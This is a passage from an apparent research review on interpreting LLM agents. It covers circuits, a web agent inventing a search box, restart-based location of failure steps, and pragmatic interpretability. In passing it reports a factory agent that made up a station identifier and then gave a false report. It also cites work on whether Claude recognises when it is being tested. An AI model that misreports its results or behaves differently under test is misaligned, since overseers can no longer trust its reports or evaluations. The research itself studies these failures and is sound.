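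The circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model rules out repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they added a mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with them.

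### What the tests would require for the search box

An explanation of the invented search box should start with the prompt features that trigger it. Patching showed that the action list affects the invented "Search", but not which property of the list matters. It could be the lack of a text field or the presence of entries typical of a car dealer's website. The product named in the task could matter too.

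The next part is the computation that turns those features into a choice. Here *F* could be the logit difference between "Search" and the first token of a valid selector value. A faithful circuit would have to favour "Search" on the pages where the model invents it and a listed element on the pages where the model chooses correctly. Both kinds of page are needed because a circuit that always produced "Search" would pass a test on the errors alone. Researchers should also compare the circuit with the model page by page, since opposite errors on different pages can cancel out in an average.

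Even removing components is harder for a web agent. To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over sentences built from the same template, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every sentence. Web pages share no such template. Swapping list entries on a saved page would provide one, but the study would then cover fewer kinds of page.

To be complete, the circuit would have to cover every route to the answer. The web agent can copy a selector from its history as well as from the list, so a circuit that covered only the list would fail once the researcher removed the list route from both the circuit and the model. To establish minimality, the researcher would have to show that each component in the circuit contributes something, which is laborious if hundreds contribute a little.

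Finally, the explanation should predict what the model will do on a new page, including which element it will invent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools this way in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their system finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and samples the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

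The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also use a tool that read the target model's activations. This held for three tools, one of them a sparse autoencoder, and for two target models. The tools usually identified the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

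Most of these behaviours were simple, and the transcript often already contained the relevant clues. The tools also only read activations, whereas patching changes them, so the result is not evidence against patching. It still sets a useful baseline for the search box. An explanation based on the model's internals should predict the model's actions better than a careful reader of the prompt can.

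### The case for new methods

Aghzal and colleagues argue in their position paper that agents need new methods because many of their failures develop over several steps. They distinguish "surface-level" failures from "trajectory-level" ones. An agent that copies a valid selector but drops its closing bracket has made a surface-level error, which is visible in the output. In their example of a trajectory-level failure, an agent asked to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's website searches Google instead and ends up on Wikipedia. The mistake is in the agent's plan, since each action is well formed.

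If the agent makes a wrong decision *k* steps before anything visibly goes wrong, patching the last step may explain only how the model continued a plan it had already adopted. Aghzal and colleagues treat the invented search box as a trajectory-level failure because it reflects such a plan. But it also fits their description of surface-level failures, since a program can spot it in a single action. They acknowledge that some cases fall in between, and this seems to be one of them, so the difficulty of explaining it is only indirect evidence about failures that build up over many steps.

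They also argue that mechanistic interpretability studies how the model chooses an action, but whether a run succeeds depends on both that choice and how the environment responds.

When the factory agent queried the made-up station identifier BOND-1, the database returned zero rows. If the database had rejected the identifier instead, the agent might have corrected itself. Even a perfect account of why the model wrote "BOND-1" would therefore not explain the false report without the database's response. Researchers can still explain a single choice, because the environment can affect the model only through its input, but explaining the failed run is a different task.

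There is also no benchmark for interpreting agents in which the causes of the agent's failures are known. Wang and colleagues knew what determined the right name because they had built the sentences. In the web-agent study, nothing indicated which input the model had relied on, so an explanation could not be checked against a known answer. Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks that specify an environment, a set of trajectories, the true failure and its trigger, and what a correct explanation would look like. Planting errors, as Gurram did with tool arguments, makes the trigger known but not the computation inside the model.

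### Replies to that case

The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of failure. Aghzal and colleagues expect the same problems in robots, tool-calling agents and coding agents, but they base this on published accounts of those agents' failures, not on experiments with the agents' activations. A larger model might invent elements through a simpler or messier mechanism.

They also left out some promising tools, such as circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. It maps how features raise or lower one another's activations on a particular prompt. These maps usually explain the next token, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) adapts the method to explain a linear probe's score. Across four categories of concept, properties of the maps predicted the probes' accuracy with a correlation of 0.91.

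The study also found that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different features. Removing the features behind the score lowered it but left most generated tokens unchanged. Removing the features behind the next token changed that token in 92 to 100% of cases but barely changed the probe's score. For the web agent, comparing these two sets of features at the start of the selector could show whether the probe's score depends on the computation that leads to "Search" or on something that accompanies it.

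The sparse autoencoder in the web-agent study learned its features from ordinary text, and nobody has shown that one trained on web agents' activations would do as badly. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features by how they relate to events in a robot's recorded behaviour. A similar method could help find a feature that becomes active when an agent abandons one plan for another, though the paper warns against assuming that such features will separate neatly into concepts. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's text history to trace an action back to earlier steps and then to individual sentences, which could narrow down which parts of a long prompt to patch.

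Perhaps the best reply is that a distributed mechanism can still have a short description. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 heads, several of which do the same job, yet three steps describe most of what they do. Similarly, many components of the web agent might each add a little evidence that the task calls for searching. Describing what this evidence adds up to and how the total affects the agent's choice would explain the choice, even if no single component mattered much.

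Aghzal and colleagues respond that partial findings fall short of a full explanation, and that causal tests quickly become unmanageable as the number of components grows. Wang and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They could not test every subset of a 26-head circuit, and most of the bad cases they found made no sense as groups of heads. Still, the difficulty of testing an explanation is not evidence that none exists.

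### Finding the step that mattered

To explain a failed run, researchers must first choose a step to analyse. The obvious choice is the step that a person or language model reading the transcript labels as the first mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels mark the point where the agent's chance of success falls.

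They restarted agents many times from intermediate steps of failed runs to estimate

*V*(*h*ₜ) = the probability of success when the agent continues from history *h*ₜ with its remaining steps.

The loss at step *t* is Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). On a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's original chance of solving the task, because *V* ends at zero. In one run, the agent lost the task at a harmless-looking search for files, which turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

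The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B to fix bugs in real software. For each restart, the researchers re-executed the recorded commands, checked that the results matched, and let the agent continue with a new random seed. They studied 47 failed runs, averaging 331 restarts each. The runs all came from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, because the chance of success can't fall much on a task that the agent almost never solves.

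Four OpenAI models then named the first mistake in each run. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator also labelled 30 of the failed runs. All six judges read ten successful runs as well, without knowing that those runs had succeeded. In the table, a label has no drop if the estimated success rate was the same or higher after the labelled step.

| Judge | Tested labels with no drop | Labels on the step with the largest drop | Successful runs said to contain a mistake |
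|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 of 46 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 46 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 36 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 26 of 34 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 12 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 5 of 10 | 2 | 1 of 10 |

The four OpenAI models gave 188 answers in total, 26 of which were "no mistake". The other 162 labelled a step, and 107 of those labels (66%) were at steps with no drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A second agent, using Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results.

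The 66% probably overstates how many labelled steps did no harm. Most estimates near a label used about 16 restarts on each side. With that many, a real fall in the agent's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.3 would look like no fall about a third of the time. Also, 43 of the labels came after the agent had almost no chance left, so even a serious mistake there could lower that chance only slightly. The finding that labels rarely marked a large loss is more robust. Of the 95 distinct labelled steps that the researchers tested, only four had a drop of 0.2 or more.

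The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agent was usually reading files or output at the time, whereas 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits. Shen and colleagues suggest that judges tend to notice a wrong idea when the agent acts on it, not when the agent adopts it.

Their curves also helped them decide when to restart a task. They picked the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. In 240 new attempts with those limits, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They estimated that restarting at the judges' labels would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points.

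However, the method often can't identify one decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half the total loss. When the researchers simulated their procedure using the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The results also depend on the agent and its step limit, since some late losses occurred because the agent was running out of steps.

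For the web agent, the right step to analyse depends on what researchers want to explain. If they want to know why the model wrote an action that was not on the list, they should analyse the step where it did so, which the harness can identify with certainty. If they want to know why the run failed, they first need to find out whether the invented action contributed to the failure. The agent might have wasted one turn on the missing search box and then clicked on "Shop", or it might already have lost the task by opening the wrong part of the site. In either case, patching the step with the invented search box could correctly explain an error that did not cause the failure. If the run failed gradually, researchers would have to study several steps.

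A large drop does not always mean that the model made a bad choice, because *h*ₜ includes the environment's response as well as the action, and an unlucky response can also lower the chance of success. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by running the agent in isolated containers without network access, but even then they could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. Live websites change more, and an agent can't undo a purchase to try again, so researchers would need saved or simulated sites.

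Researchers could also apply the idea within a single action. They could restart the model's writing repeatedly from the end of the prompt, the end of the thought, and the end of the action type, and count how often the restarts from each point lead to an invented element. Without using activations, this would show when the invention becomes likely. A probe or patching experiment could then focus on that point.

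### Is partial understanding enough?

Some researchers think interpretability can be worthwhile without a full explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside interpretability research. Partial insights can rule out hypotheses or guide the design of a solution. An error detector can help a system decide whether to use a model's answer or pass the task to another method, even if nobody knows why the detector works.

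They also require an intervention to beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, carry over to other settings, and leave unrelated behaviour intact. By these standards, the web-agent steering result is promising but incomplete, since it lacks a comparison with prompting and carried over only partly to a new list format.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the end of 2025, describes a similar shift by the company's interpretability team, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could measure progress. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering, or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is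 being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

One objection is that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues attribute this view to David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, and they agree that exploratory work has value. Aghzal and colleagues add that behavioural tests can miss rare failures, and that training a model to avoid a failure can change its internals in ways those tests don't detect. If researchers knew which components commit the model to a plan, developers could monitor those components before a failure appeared.

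An explanation would help developers predict when a detector or a correction will stop working. They could not have predicted from the AUC of the web agent's probe that a numbered list would weaken it, but they might have if they had known what information the probe used. For invented page elements, developers can manage without this knowledge, because automatic labels make it easy to retest a probe after each change. An explanation would be more valuable for errors such as requesting a forecast for Manchester instead of London, where the call looks valid and someone has to work out what the user wanted before the probe can be retested.
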